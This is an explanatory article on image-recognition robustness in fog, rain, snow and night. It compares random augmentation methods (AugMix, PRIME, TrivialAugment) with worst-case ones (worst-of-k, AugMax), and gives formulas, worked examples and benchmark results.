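# Worst-case versus random augmentation for image recognition in real fog, rain, snow and night

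## Random, worst-case and weather-like training images

Image recognition models are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs to name, locate or outline the things in a picture. Most photographs in the large driving datasets show clear days, and models trained on them make many more mistakes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Collecting bad-weather photographs is the obvious remedy, but labelling them is slow. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) describes 4,006 driving photographs taken in those four conditions, each of which took an average of 3.3 hours to label pixel by pixel.

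Developers therefore often augment the clear photographs they already have, which means altering the images but keeping their labels, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. A picture of a bus is still a picture of a bus after a program darkens it, blurs it or adds artificial fog. Each photograph passes through the network many times during training, usually with a new alteration each time.

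In random augmentation, the developer sets a distribution over operations, strengths and mixing weights, and the training program samples from it without regard to the model's errors. AugMix, for example, blends several randomly altered copies of an image into one. When the operations imitate fog, rain, snow or night, the method is sampled weather augmentation. In worst-case, or adversarial, augmentation, the program searches an allowed set of alterations at each training step for one that raises the current model's loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the label.

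Weather-like training images clearly help when the test weather is simulated too. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compares drone detectors trained with different proportions of foggy images. The detectors trained only on clean images had the lowest average scores in fog, and their scores varied most as the fog's thickness changed. The test fog was synthetic, so the result does not show how the detectors would do in real fog.

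### The usual experiment

The standard test is to train a model on clear images and then measure its performance, without further training, on photographs of bad weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC, without adding simulated weather. Detection scores fell by as much as 62.9% at night in relative terms, so a detector that scored 50 on clear images would score about 19. To study augmentation, researchers run this experiment with two or more training recipes and compare the bad-weather scores.

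Training without any images from the test conditions is called domain generalization. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from domain adaptation, in which the developer may use unlabelled images from those conditions. The distinction matters when comparing methods, because a method that uses real foggy photographs, even unlabelled ones, has information that ordinary random augmentation does not.

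In the ACDC experiments, the segmentation network HRNet, trained on Cityscapes, scored 80.4 on that dataset's clear-weather images and 35.3 on ACDC. The same architecture scored 75.0 on ACDC after training on ACDC's own training images. Most of the gap therefore came from the training data rather than from fog or darkness hiding the scene, although training on ACDC also exposes a network to the dataset's camera and its Swiss roads.

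Those results are from 2021. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a shift since then to foundation models, which are pretrained on very large datasets, and reports significant gains from it. Bai and colleagues, for instance, build on two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, without changing their weights. An augmentation that helped an older network may help these models less.

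### How researchers score the models

Different tasks use different scores. In classification, the model gives the whole image one label, and accuracy is the share of correct labels. Corruption accuracy is the average classification accuracy over a benchmark's synthetic corruptions, which are distortions that software adds to clean images.

ImageNet-C is the benchmark that recurs most often. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Four of the corruptions count as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the rest are noise, blur and digital distortions such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure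 how models cope with new distortions.

A model can therefore become much more accurate on the corruptions without handling weather any better. The 15 corruptions do not include rain or night. Some papers instead report mean corruption error (lower is better), which divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network.

In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021) describes segmentation as classifying every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). Suppose that 100 pixels of an image show road and the model marks 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly. The two regions share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the intersection over union for road is 80/120, or 67%. The mIoU is the average of this score over all classes, and higher is better. Bicycles count as much as road in this average, though they fill far fewer pixels.

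In object detection, the model draws boxes around objects and assigns each box a confidence. A box is correct if it overlaps a true box of the same class by more than some threshold, often an intersection over union of 0.5. Average precision, or AP, summarizes how many of the boxes are correct and how many of the objects the model finds as the required confidence is lowered. Higher AP is better. Researchers usually average AP over classes, which can make the result depend on a handful of objects. The night images that Mahin and colleagues used contain 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks, and such an average weights the two classes equally.

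### Two objectives, and worst-of-k between them

Random and worst-case augmentation differ in one term of the quantity that training minimizes. Let $x$ be a training image, $y$ its label and $w$ the weights of the network. Let $\delta$ stand for the settings of an alteration, such as the density of the fog, and $G(x,\delta)$ for the altered image. The loss is $\ell$. Random augmentation draws $\delta$ from a fixed distribution $r$ and minimizes the average loss:

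$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\; \ell(G(x,\delta), y; w) \Big]$$

Worst-case augmentation minimizes the loss on the hardest alteration in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \ell(G(x,\delta), y; w) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average over". Both objectives average over the training images and differ only in how they treat the possible alterations of each image. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives both forms for small changes added to the pixels. The version with a general $G$ comes from *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020).

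The search for the maximum inside each training step, called the inner maximization, is only approximate in practice. One method computes how the loss changes with the settings and adjusts them to increase it. This works well for pixel noise but can fail elsewhere. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. They found that the loss had many local maxima, so this method missed failures that an exhaustive search found. The exhaustive search tried every combination of 31 rotations, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 per image, which is far too many to repeat at every training step.

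They trained instead with a rule they call worst-of-k, which draws k random alterations of each image, runs the model on each, and trains on the one with the highest loss. With k equal to 1 this is random augmentation, and as k grows it approaches the exhaustive search. With k equal to 10, each image needs ten forward passes through the network and one backward pass (the step that computes the weight update), while ordinary training needs one of each. Training took roughly six times as long.

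In *MaxUp*, Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) applied the same rule to existing random augmentations, typically with four draws, and described it as a "lightweight" variant of adversarial training. They consider the extra computation insignificant, but by a simple count, four draws need five passes where ordinary training needs two. A competing method could use the extra passes to train for longer.

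Gong and colleagues also show that, for small Gaussian noise centred on zero, training on the maximum loss over several random draws adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. Averaging the loss over many draws leaves it almost unchanged because the increases and decreases cancel to first order, whereas taking the maximum keeps the increases. The penalty grows with the strength of the noise and, slowly, with the number of draws. Because the derivation assumes small noise, it offers at most an intuition for a change as large as added snow.

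### An example with three alterations

Suppose the allowed set holds three alterations of one image, and the current model's losses on them are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3. A random draw is equally likely to pick each one, so the average loss is 1.0. Two draws with replacement give nine equally likely pairs. The higher loss is 2.3 in five of the pairs, 0.5 in three and 0.2 in one, so its expected value is (5 × 2.3 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.2) / 9, or about 1.47.

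| | Random draw | Worst of two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that use the alteration with loss 0.2 | 1/3 | 1/9 | none |
| Steps that use the alteration with loss 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | none |
| Steps that use the alteration with loss 2.3 | 1/3 | 5/9 | all |
| Expected training loss | 1.0 | 1.47 | 2.3 |

These numbers describe a single moment in training. As the model improves on the hardest alteration, the loss on it falls, and once that loss drops below 0.5, the worst-case rule switches to another alteration. Over time, worst-case training can therefore use much of the allowed set, and the model's errors determine the order.

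A realistic set also contains far more than three alterations. If 1% of the possible alterations make the model misclassify the image, ten random draws include at least one of them only about 10% of the time, so worst-of-10 is much closer to random augmentation than its name suggests.

### Why either could do better on real weather

Real fog varies in density, colour and lighting, and a developer who has no foggy photographs cannot know which variations will matter. Random augmentation spreads training over many appearances, which raises the chance that real fog resembles something the model has already learned to handle. Worst-case augmentation is more efficient. A model that already recognizes a bus in most altered pictures learns little from more of them, and selecting for high loss focuses training on the pictures where it still fails.

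Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) call these two properties diversity and hardness in *AugMax*. Diversity is how widely the augmented images spread over possible appearances, and hardness is how high the current model's loss is on them. In a plot of one network's internal features, they found that AugMix images spread widely but rarely fell near the boundaries between classes, while images altered by adversarial pixel noise clustered in a small region around those boundaries. Their method, AugMax, draws operations at random and then searches for the mixture that gives the model the highest loss.

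Terminology varies between papers. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) defines "diversity" as the final training loss under an augmentation, which is closer to hardness as defined above. Its other measure, affinity, is the change in a clean-trained model's accuracy when the test images are augmented, so a strongly negative value indicates images unlike those the model was trained on. Across 204 augmentations on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, neither measure alone predicted accuracy, but the two together did much better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) reports the same pattern from several studies. Making training images harder may therefore not improve accuracy if it also makes them less like any images the model will be used on.

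Another difficulty for worst-case training is that weather does not adapt to a model's weaknesses, and the scores described above are averages over test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average performance on corruptions that are independent of the classifier from worst-case performance on changes tailored to it. Engstrom and colleagues' best model reached 56% accuracy on ImageNet, against 34% for a network trained with random rotations and shifts, but the test used the worst rotation and shift found by a search. On photographs of real fog, worst-case training can help only indirectly, by fixing weaknesses that the fog also happens to expose.

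Robey, Chamon and colleagues argue that worst-case training can be too conservative, since a few rare alterations may dominate it and reduce ordinary accuracy. They propose ignoring a chosen fraction of the hardest alterations. If that fraction is one third, training in the example above would ignore the loss of 2.3 and minimize the loss of 0.5 instead. Dropping the harder alteration would be a mistake if it resembles real snow.

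### Why the allowed set matters

A search can only find appearances that the allowed set contains. Robey, Hassani and Pappas point out that classic adversarial training lets each pixel change only by a small amount, which cannot turn a sunny street into a snowy one. They replace pixel noise with a model of natural variation, the $G(x,\delta)$ of the formulas above, in which $\delta$ might range from a dusting of snow to a blizzard. Weather, unlike rotation, has no exact formula, so they train a generative network on unlabelled photographs to produce its effects. If those photographs show the test conditions, the experiment is no longer strict domain generalization, however the program picks $\delta$.

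A set can also be too wide. Parts of many real bad-weather photographs are unreadable even to people, and ACDC's annotators used clear-weather pictures of the same places to label them. If a fog simulator has no upper limit, the loss for a picture of a bus is highest when the fog is dense enough to hide the bus, so worst-case training will keep presenting a grey rectangle labelled "bus". Random draws from the same simulator would produce that image only occasionally.

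Researchers can easily mistake the effect of which transformations a method uses for the effect of how it selects among them. If one method picks the worst of many weather effects and another draws at random from flips and crops, the first method's better score in real snow may come entirely from the weather effects. A cleaner design keeps the image generator fixed and varies only the selection. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this by using one learned weather model for random, worst-of-k and gradient-based training.

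## How random mixing builds diverse training images

A worst-case method has to beat the best random one, and random augmentation has improved a great deal since developers relied on flips and crops. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) described a recipe that much of the later work starts from, including AugMax's adversarial mixing.

### AugMix step by step

AugMix uses simple image operations such as rotating, shearing and shifting, posterizing (which reduces the number of colour levels) and solarizing (which inverts the bright pixels). For each training image $x$, the program does the following:

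1. It makes three copies of the image and passes each through its own chain of one, two or three randomly chosen operations, with random strengths.
2. It draws three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to one and uses them to average the three altered copies, pixel by pixel.
3. It draws a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends this average with the original.

If $c_i(x)$ is the output of chain $i$, the final image is

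$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

By default, all combinations of weights are equally likely, and so are all values of $m$, so on average the original contributes half of the final image and each chain contributes a sixth. A typical result looks like several faint, overlapping copies of the same bus, slightly rotated or shifted and in odd colours.

Each operation added to a chain makes the training images more varied but less like anything a camera would record, and after a few operations the object may be unrecognizable. Averaging the original image with the results of several short chains keeps the variety and limits the distortion.

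AugMix also changes the loss. The program makes two blended images from each original and runs all three through the network. Let $p$ be the class probabilities that the network gives for the original, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the blended images. Training minimizes

$$\ell(p, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p;\, p_1;\, p_2)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second is a consistency loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three sets of probabilities disagree, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $M = (p + p_1 + p_2)/3$ as their average,

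$$\mathrm{JS}(p;\, p_1;\, p_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]$ is the sum of $p_c \log(p_c/M_c)$ over the classes $c$. It is zero when $p$ equals $M$ and grows as the two differ more. Suppose the only classes are bus and truck, and the network gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 on the original and one blended image, but 0.3 on the other blended image. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.19. If all three probabilities were 0.9, the divergence would be zero. The divergence has an upper limit, so one garbled image cannot dominate a training step.

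The label $y$ appears only in the first term. Plain random augmentation computes the label loss on the altered image, whereas AugMix uses the altered images only to train the network to make the same prediction on them as on the original.

### Where AugMix's gain comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues left out the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness, Cutout (which blanks out a patch of the image), noise and blur. AugMix reduced the average error of four network types from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10, and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes.

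Networks trained on adversarial pixel noise did much worse, with errors of 27.2% and 55.2%. Their error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 17.3%, against 5.4% for standard training. The narrow set of allowed changes contributed to this result at least as much as selecting the worst case did.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of the recipe on one network in an ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time. The error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with random chains alone. Adding the consistency loss to the chains lowered it to 14.7%, adding mixing instead lowered it to 13.1%, and the full method lowered it to 11.2%. Random operations alone accounted for 9.9 points of the 15.7-point reduction. On CIFAR-100-C, the consistency loss lowered the error by 3.9 points even after mixing, so comparing a method that uses this loss with one that does not can easily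 mislead.

The operations alone helped less on ImageNet-C. Random chains without mixing or the consistency loss lowered the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 76.1, while full AugMix lowered it to 68.4. Mixing and the consistency loss therefore produced most of the gain on these larger photographs.

AugMix helped least with weather. Averaged by category, the published corruption errors fell by about 14 points on noise, 13 on blur and on digital distortions, and 9 on weather. AugMix's error on fog was 67, slightly worse than the 64 of AutoAugment, an older method that searches for a good augmentation policy in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues ran AutoAugment without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

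### Overlap that remains after the exclusions

Excluding the test corruptions by name may not keep similar effects out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) pointed out in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something very like motion blur, and that solarizing adds bright pixels much as impulse noise does. AugMix uses both operations.

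To measure how closely an augmentation resembles a corruption, they ran altered images through a trained network and recorded how each transformation changed its internal features on average. They then measured the distance from a corruption to the nearest of 100,000 random draws from an augmentation scheme. Across 512 schemes, built from every subset of nine basic operations, a shorter distance was associated with a lower error. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Among the weather corruptions, the correlation was poor for brightness, and the distance did not predict AutoAugment's error on fog.

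They used the nearest draw rather than the average one because of a small experiment with impulse noise. They trained networks on a mixture of noisy and motion-blurred images and tested them on noisy images. The error stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. If a few close examples are enough, a random method can succeed without searching for hard cases, as long as its range of operations is wide enough to include something close to the test condition. But the experiment used the same kind of noise for training and testing, which isn't possible with an unseen kind of fog.

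Mintun and colleagues also built ImageNet-C̄, a benchmark of ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C but be about as hard for a standard network. AugMix lowered the error by 8.9 percentage points on ImageNet-C and by 5.3 on ImageNet-C̄, so part of the gain was specific to ImageNet-C, but much of it carried over to the new corruptions.

### PRIME's filters, warps and colour maps

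AugMix inherited its operations from earlier work on clean accuracy. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, replaced them with three broad families of random transformation:

- **Filters.** Each pixel keeps its own value and gains a random weighted sum of the 3 × 3 block around it. The nine weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero.
- **Warps.** Each point of the image moves by a small, smoothly varying amount. The displacement is a sum of sine waves with random heights and is zero at the borders.
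- **Colour maps.** A pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 becomes $v + \sum_n \beta_n \sin(\pi n v)$ in each colour channel, with random coefficients $\beta_n$. Because the sines vanish at 0 and 1, black stays black and white stays white.

Modas and colleagues use maximum-entropy distributions, which assume nothing beyond a given average strength and smoothness. For the filters, this gives independent, normally distributed weights. The aim is to cover as many distortions as possible, rather than the dozen or so that someone programmed.

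The mixing resembles AugMix's. The program applies three chains of up to three transformations to the original image, then averages the results with the original using random weights. All four images have the same expected weight, so the original contributes about a quarter of the final image on average, rather than half as in AugMix.

The mathematics does not determine how strong the transformations should be, so Modas and colleagues chose the maximum strengths by eye, looking for the largest distortion that left the object recognizable. When they later scaled all the strengths up and down, corruption accuracy peaked near their chosen setting on ImageNet-100 (a subset with 100 classes) and at about a fifth of that setting on CIFAR-10. Beyond the peak, accuracy declined slightly on both clean and corrupted images.

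PRIME had higher corruption accuracy than AugMix on all four benchmarks:

| Corruption accuracy (%) | Standard | AugMix | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.0 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-100-C | 49.7 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 39.2 | 48.3 | 55.0 |

The last row is the least controlled comparison. Modas and colleagues took the AugMix network from a public collection, but made their own by fine-tuning an already trained network, leaving out the consistency loss to save computation. PRIME also had lower clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, at 85.9% against AugMix's 88.7%. Clean accuracy is not a reliable sign of robustness, since *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the two across five augmentation methods.

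About two thirds of PRIME's 10.9-point gain over AugMix on ImageNet-100-C comes from the three noise corruptions, where accuracy rose from about 45% to 80%. Average accuracy on the four weather corruptions rose from 60.7% to 67.0%. Snow and frost improved by 12 and 16 points, but fog fell from 60.2% to 57.2%. PRIME was 7 points ahead on fog in the full ImageNet-C and 2 points behind in CIFAR-10-C. These results do not establish that PRIME is better than AugMix even on artificial fog.

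### Filters help with weather, and colour maps do not

Modas and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet-100 with each family alone and in combination, without the consistency loss:

| Transformations | All corruptions | Noise | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 54.8 |
| Filters | 64.1 | 60.7 | 66.6 |
| Warps | 53.8 | 30.1 | 57.6 |
| Colour maps | 59.9 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| Filters and warps | 64.5 | 58.5 | 66.8 |
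| Filters and colour maps | 67.5 | 77.2 | 65.3 |
| Warps and colour maps | 63.3 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 66.0 |

Colour maps alone raised overall accuracy by 10.2 points but did not improve weather accuracy. Filters alone raised weather accuracy by 11.8 points, and adding the other two families brought no further improvement. A developer who cared only about weather could therefore drop the colour maps without losing accuracy there, though all three families are worth keeping for the overall average.

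This is surprising, since fog washes out colours and a colour map seems the natural way to imitate that. The formula may explain it. For ImageNet, the sine waves can have frequencies as high as 500, so two neighbouring pixels with nearly the same value can end up with quite different colours. The result looks like grain, which fits the large gain on noise. The weights of a random filter, however, need not cancel, so it can brighten or darken whole regions. Modas and colleagues found that blending filtered images with the original changed brightness and contrast, and they show examples that resemble the benchmark's frost and fog. Smoother colour maps might have helped more with weather, but the team chose high frequencies because these covered more kinds of distortion.

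### How near random images come to the test corruptions

PRIME then tested whether its random images come close to the corruptions. It took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and made all 75 ImageNet-C versions of each, plus 100 random augmentations, roughly as many as a network sees of one image during training. For every corrupted version, it found the nearest of the 100 augmentations, measuring distance in the internal features of SimCLRv2, a network that learned from images without labels.

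| Nearest distance (× 1,000) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image only | 25.38 | 6.44 |
| AugMix without mixing | 20.57 | 3.56 |
| AugMix | 17.48 | 2.61 |
| PRIME without mixing | 10.61 | 1.88 |
| PRIME | 7.71 | 1.61 |

Mixing reduced the average distance by about 3 units for both methods, while changing the transformations reduced it by about 10, so the wider families of transformations did more than mixing to bring training images near the test corruptions. This varied by corruption. For blurs, AugMix's nearest images looked more similar to the corruption than PRIME's did, which is consistent with AugMix's better accuracy on several blurs.

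The test measures how close the augmented images come to the 15 corruptions, which is narrower than diversity. A scheme could score almost perfectly by copying those corruptions and covering very little else, while widely varied images would score badly if none resembled them. Diversity helps to the extent that some of the images resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. PRIME's lead over AugMix shrank from 10.9 points to 4.0 on the ImageNet-100 version of ImageNet-C̄. Real fog could be nearer to PRIME's images than the benchmark's fog is, or much further away, and we can't tell which from these distances.

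A further experiment suggests that a modest amount of variety provides much of the benefit. Modas and colleagues added a fixed number of altered copies of each image to the dataset, instead of generating new ones throughout training, and kept the number of weight updates the same. With one PRIME copy of each ImageNet-100 image, accuracy on corrupted images was 65%, higher than AugMix achieved with new images every time. Four copies gave 67.2%, and new copies throughout training gave 68.8%.

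### Simpler baselines and newer results

Two simpler methods became common baselines. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) applies $N$ operations, drawn at random from a list of 14, at one shared strength $M$. This removes the separate policy search that AutoAugment needs, but the developer still has to tune $N$ and $M$. Müller and Hutter (2021) report that this tuning can take 4 to 80 times the compute of a single training run. Their method, *TrivialAugment*, needs no tuning. It applies one random operation at one random strength, and it reached 78.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, against 77.6% for RandAugment. Both methods are aimed at clean accuracy, and their usual lists include the contrast and brightness operations that AugMix avoids.

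AugMix is no longer the leading method. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on small images, mostly with the same network. Their own method adds images from a generative model to the training set, repaints some of the images in the style of random paintings, and applies TrivialAugment.

| Corruption accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
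|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 48.1 | 24.7 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1 | 65.0 | 39.6 |
| TrivialAugment, erased patches and noise | 91.7 | 71.2 | 40.3 |
| Siedel and colleagues' method | 91.4 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

TrivialAugment alone beat AugMix on all three benchmarks, though its operations overlap with some of the test corruptions. After adding noise and erased patches and training for longer, Siedel and colleagues reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Their large lead on TinyImageNet-C comes partly from extra data, because the generative model was trained on ImageNet. Random repainting combined with TrivialAugment still reached 44.4% on that benchmark without generated images. Adding AugMix's consistency loss to their full method changed corruption accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and lowered it by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C, so the benefit of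 that loss depends on the rest of the training method.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports mean corruption errors on full-size photographs for ResNet-50, a standard network, of 76.7 with ordinary training, 72.8 with AugMix and 70.3 with TrivialAugment. A modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimization reached 66.5. The paper's own method, which keeps the more stable parts of a network's computation and makes varied copies of them, lowered this to 61.5. PRIME's figure was 57.5, from the same starting point of 76.7, so it is still competitive for this network. ConvNeXt, a newer architecture, reached 53.6 with a modern recipe and no special robustness method.

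AugMix's score on ResNet-50 varies with the training recipe. It was 68.4 in the original paper, 65.3 for the public network that Modas and colleagues used, and 72.8 in the tests by Yang and colleagues. This 7.5-point spread is three times the difference between AugMix and TrivialAugment in the 2026 comparison.

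## How AugMax picks the hardest mixture, and where its gain comes from

PRIME and TrivialAugment improved on AugMix by changing the random transformations. AugMax keeps AugMix's randomly altered copies but searches for the hardest proportions in which to blend them, instead of drawing the proportions at random. Part of its reported gain comes from changes that Wang and colleagues also made to the network's normalization layers and the training loss, so comparing AugMax with AugMix does not isolate the effect of worst-case selection.

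### The search inside each training step

For each training image $x$, the program first draws operations and strengths at random and produces several altered copies. With three copies, the blended image $g(x; m, w)$ follows the AugMix formula, in which $m$ is the original's share and the weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ divide the rest among the copies. The copies then stay fixed while the program looks for the blend $m$ and the weights $w$ that give the highest loss:

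$$\max_{m,\,w}\; \ell\big(g(x; m, w),\, y\big) \quad \text{with } 0 \le m \le 1,\;\; w_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Gradient ascent on the weights themselves could make one of them negative or push their sum away from one. AugMax avoids this by adjusting unrestricted numbers $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and converting them into weights with the softmax function, $w_i = e^{p_i} / \sum_j e^{p_j}$. (These are not the class probabilities that $p$ stood for in AugMix's loss.) The search runs as follows:

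1. Choose random starting values for $m$ and $p$.
2. Compute how the loss changes with $m$ and with each $p_i$, and move each of them by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. If $m$ leaves the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest end.
3. Rebuild the image with the new values and run the model on it. Stop if the model now misclassifies the image.
4. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a maximum number of steps.

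The published step counts for finding that maximum are inconsistent. The paper's main text gives five steps for ImageNet and ten for the other datasets, but the appendix gives five for all experiments. The example commands that Wang and colleagues published with their code use ten for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### One ascent step in numbers

Suppose the three weights start equal, and that the loss rises at rates of 0, 1 and 3 as the weights of the three copies increase. Because the weights must add up to one, raising one lowers the others. What matters is whether a copy's rate is above or below the weighted average, which is 4/3 here. If $r_i$ is the rate for copy $i$, the softmax gives

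$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = w_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\Big)$$

or about (−0.44, −0.11, 0.56). Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 would multiply these by 0.1 and add them to $p$, which gives weights of about (0.319, 0.329, 0.352).

AugMax takes a somewhat larger step because it uses only the sign of each gradient. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ fall by 0.1 and $p_3$ rises by 0.1, however steep the slopes are. The table continues both versions, assuming that the rates stay the same and the model never misclassifies the image.

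| Steps | Weights, plain gradient | Weights, sign only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.319, 0.329, 0.352 | 0.310, 0.310, 0.379 |
| 5 | 0.262, 0.303, 0.435 | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 |
| 10 | 0.198, 0.254, 0.547 | 0.107, 0.107, 0.787 |
| Worst case | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

With constant rates, the worst case puts all the weight on the third copy. Five sign steps achieve about 36% of the possible increase in loss, and ten achieve about 68%.

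### How far AugMax stays from the worst case

Five steps can change the ratio between two weights by a factor of at most $e$ (about 2.7), and ten steps by a factor of at most about 7.4. A copy that starts with a very small weight still has a small one at the end, so the search preserves much of AugMix's randomness.

The blend $m$ can move much further. It starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and can change by 0.5 in five steps, or cross the whole range in ten. If the loss always rises as the original image's share of the mixture falls, and the search never stops early, five steps would reduce that share from an average of a half to an eighth. A random method that uses less of the original may therefore achieve some of the gain AugMax gets from selecting hard mixtures. PRIME already uses less of it, with mixtures that contain about a quarter of the original on average.

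Early stopping also keeps the search from reaching the maximum loss. AugMax takes the idea from work on adversarial pixel noise by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They observed that images with the highest possible loss can end up deep among images of another class in the network's internal features, which makes the classes hard to separate. They therefore stopped the search around the point where the model first misclassifies the image. The resulting images are only mildly hard for a weak model and become harder as the model improves. The shorter searches also take less computation.

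AugMax's search stops at the first error it detects after a step. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. The search can stop at a loss just above 0.69 even if another mixture of the same copies has a loss of 3. If the model already misclassifies the random starting mixture, the search usually takes only one small step, so the training image hardly differs from an AugMix image.

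This may matter more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A trained ResNet-18, the network used in the ImageNet commands, misclassifies roughly 30% of clean ImageNet photographs, compared with around 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images for a similar network. Many more searches should therefore end after one step on ImageNet, which could help explain why AugMax gains less there.

AugMax's largest restriction is that, unlike Adversarial AutoAugment and some other methods, it never searches over the operations or their strengths. Once the program has drawn three copies, it can adjust only three independent numbers, $m$ and two of the weights, whereas adversarial pixel noise can adjust about 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet photograph. AugMix could have randomly drawn any mixture that AugMax finds, so the search changes how often each mixture appears in training but adds no new mixtures. If none of the copies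 looks anything like fog, the search cannot produce it.

### Training on the selected mixture

After the search, AugMax trains on the original image $x$ and the selected mixture $x^*$ together. The loss for each image is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(x^*, y) + \ell(x, y)\big] + \lambda\, L_c(x, x^*)$$

where $L_c$ is a consistency loss like AugMix's. AugMix applies the label loss only to the original. AugMax moves half of it to the altered image, so the network learns directly that the hard mixture is a bus as well as learning to treat it like the original. A random mixture could go into the same loss, so this change has nothing to do with selecting the worst case.

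The AugMax loss uses one altered image, whereas AugMix compares the predictions for the original with those for two. This change may also work against AugMax, because Hendrycks and colleagues found that using only one altered image did not work as well.

Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 on the CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet and to 12 on ImageNet, except for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where they set it to 1. That exception suggests that the best weight depends on the network and dataset, so a fair comparison should tune it for the random method too.

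### Why AugMax needed DuBIN

AugMax varies the training images more than AugMix does, and Wang and colleagues found that this made training harder. To address this, they introduced a new normalization layer called DuBIN (Dual-Batch-and-Instance Normalization), which combines two earlier ideas.

Most image networks use batch normalization, which subtracts a feature's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. This works poorly when the batch contains two very different kinds of image. Suppose a feature averages 2 on clean images and 6 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. After normalization, clean images average −0.9 and altered ones 0.9, so later layers receive two clusters. If each group were normalized with its own statistics, both would average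 0.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, identified this mismatch as a likely reason why adversarial pixel noise harms accuracy on clean images. Training EfficientNet-B3 only on images with such noise reduced its clean ImageNet accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both clean and adversarial images, using separate batch normalization for each and sharing the other layers. The extra normalization layers are needed only during training. Compared with ordinary training, AdvProp lowered the mean corruption error of the six smallest EfficientNets by 2.1 to 6.1 points.

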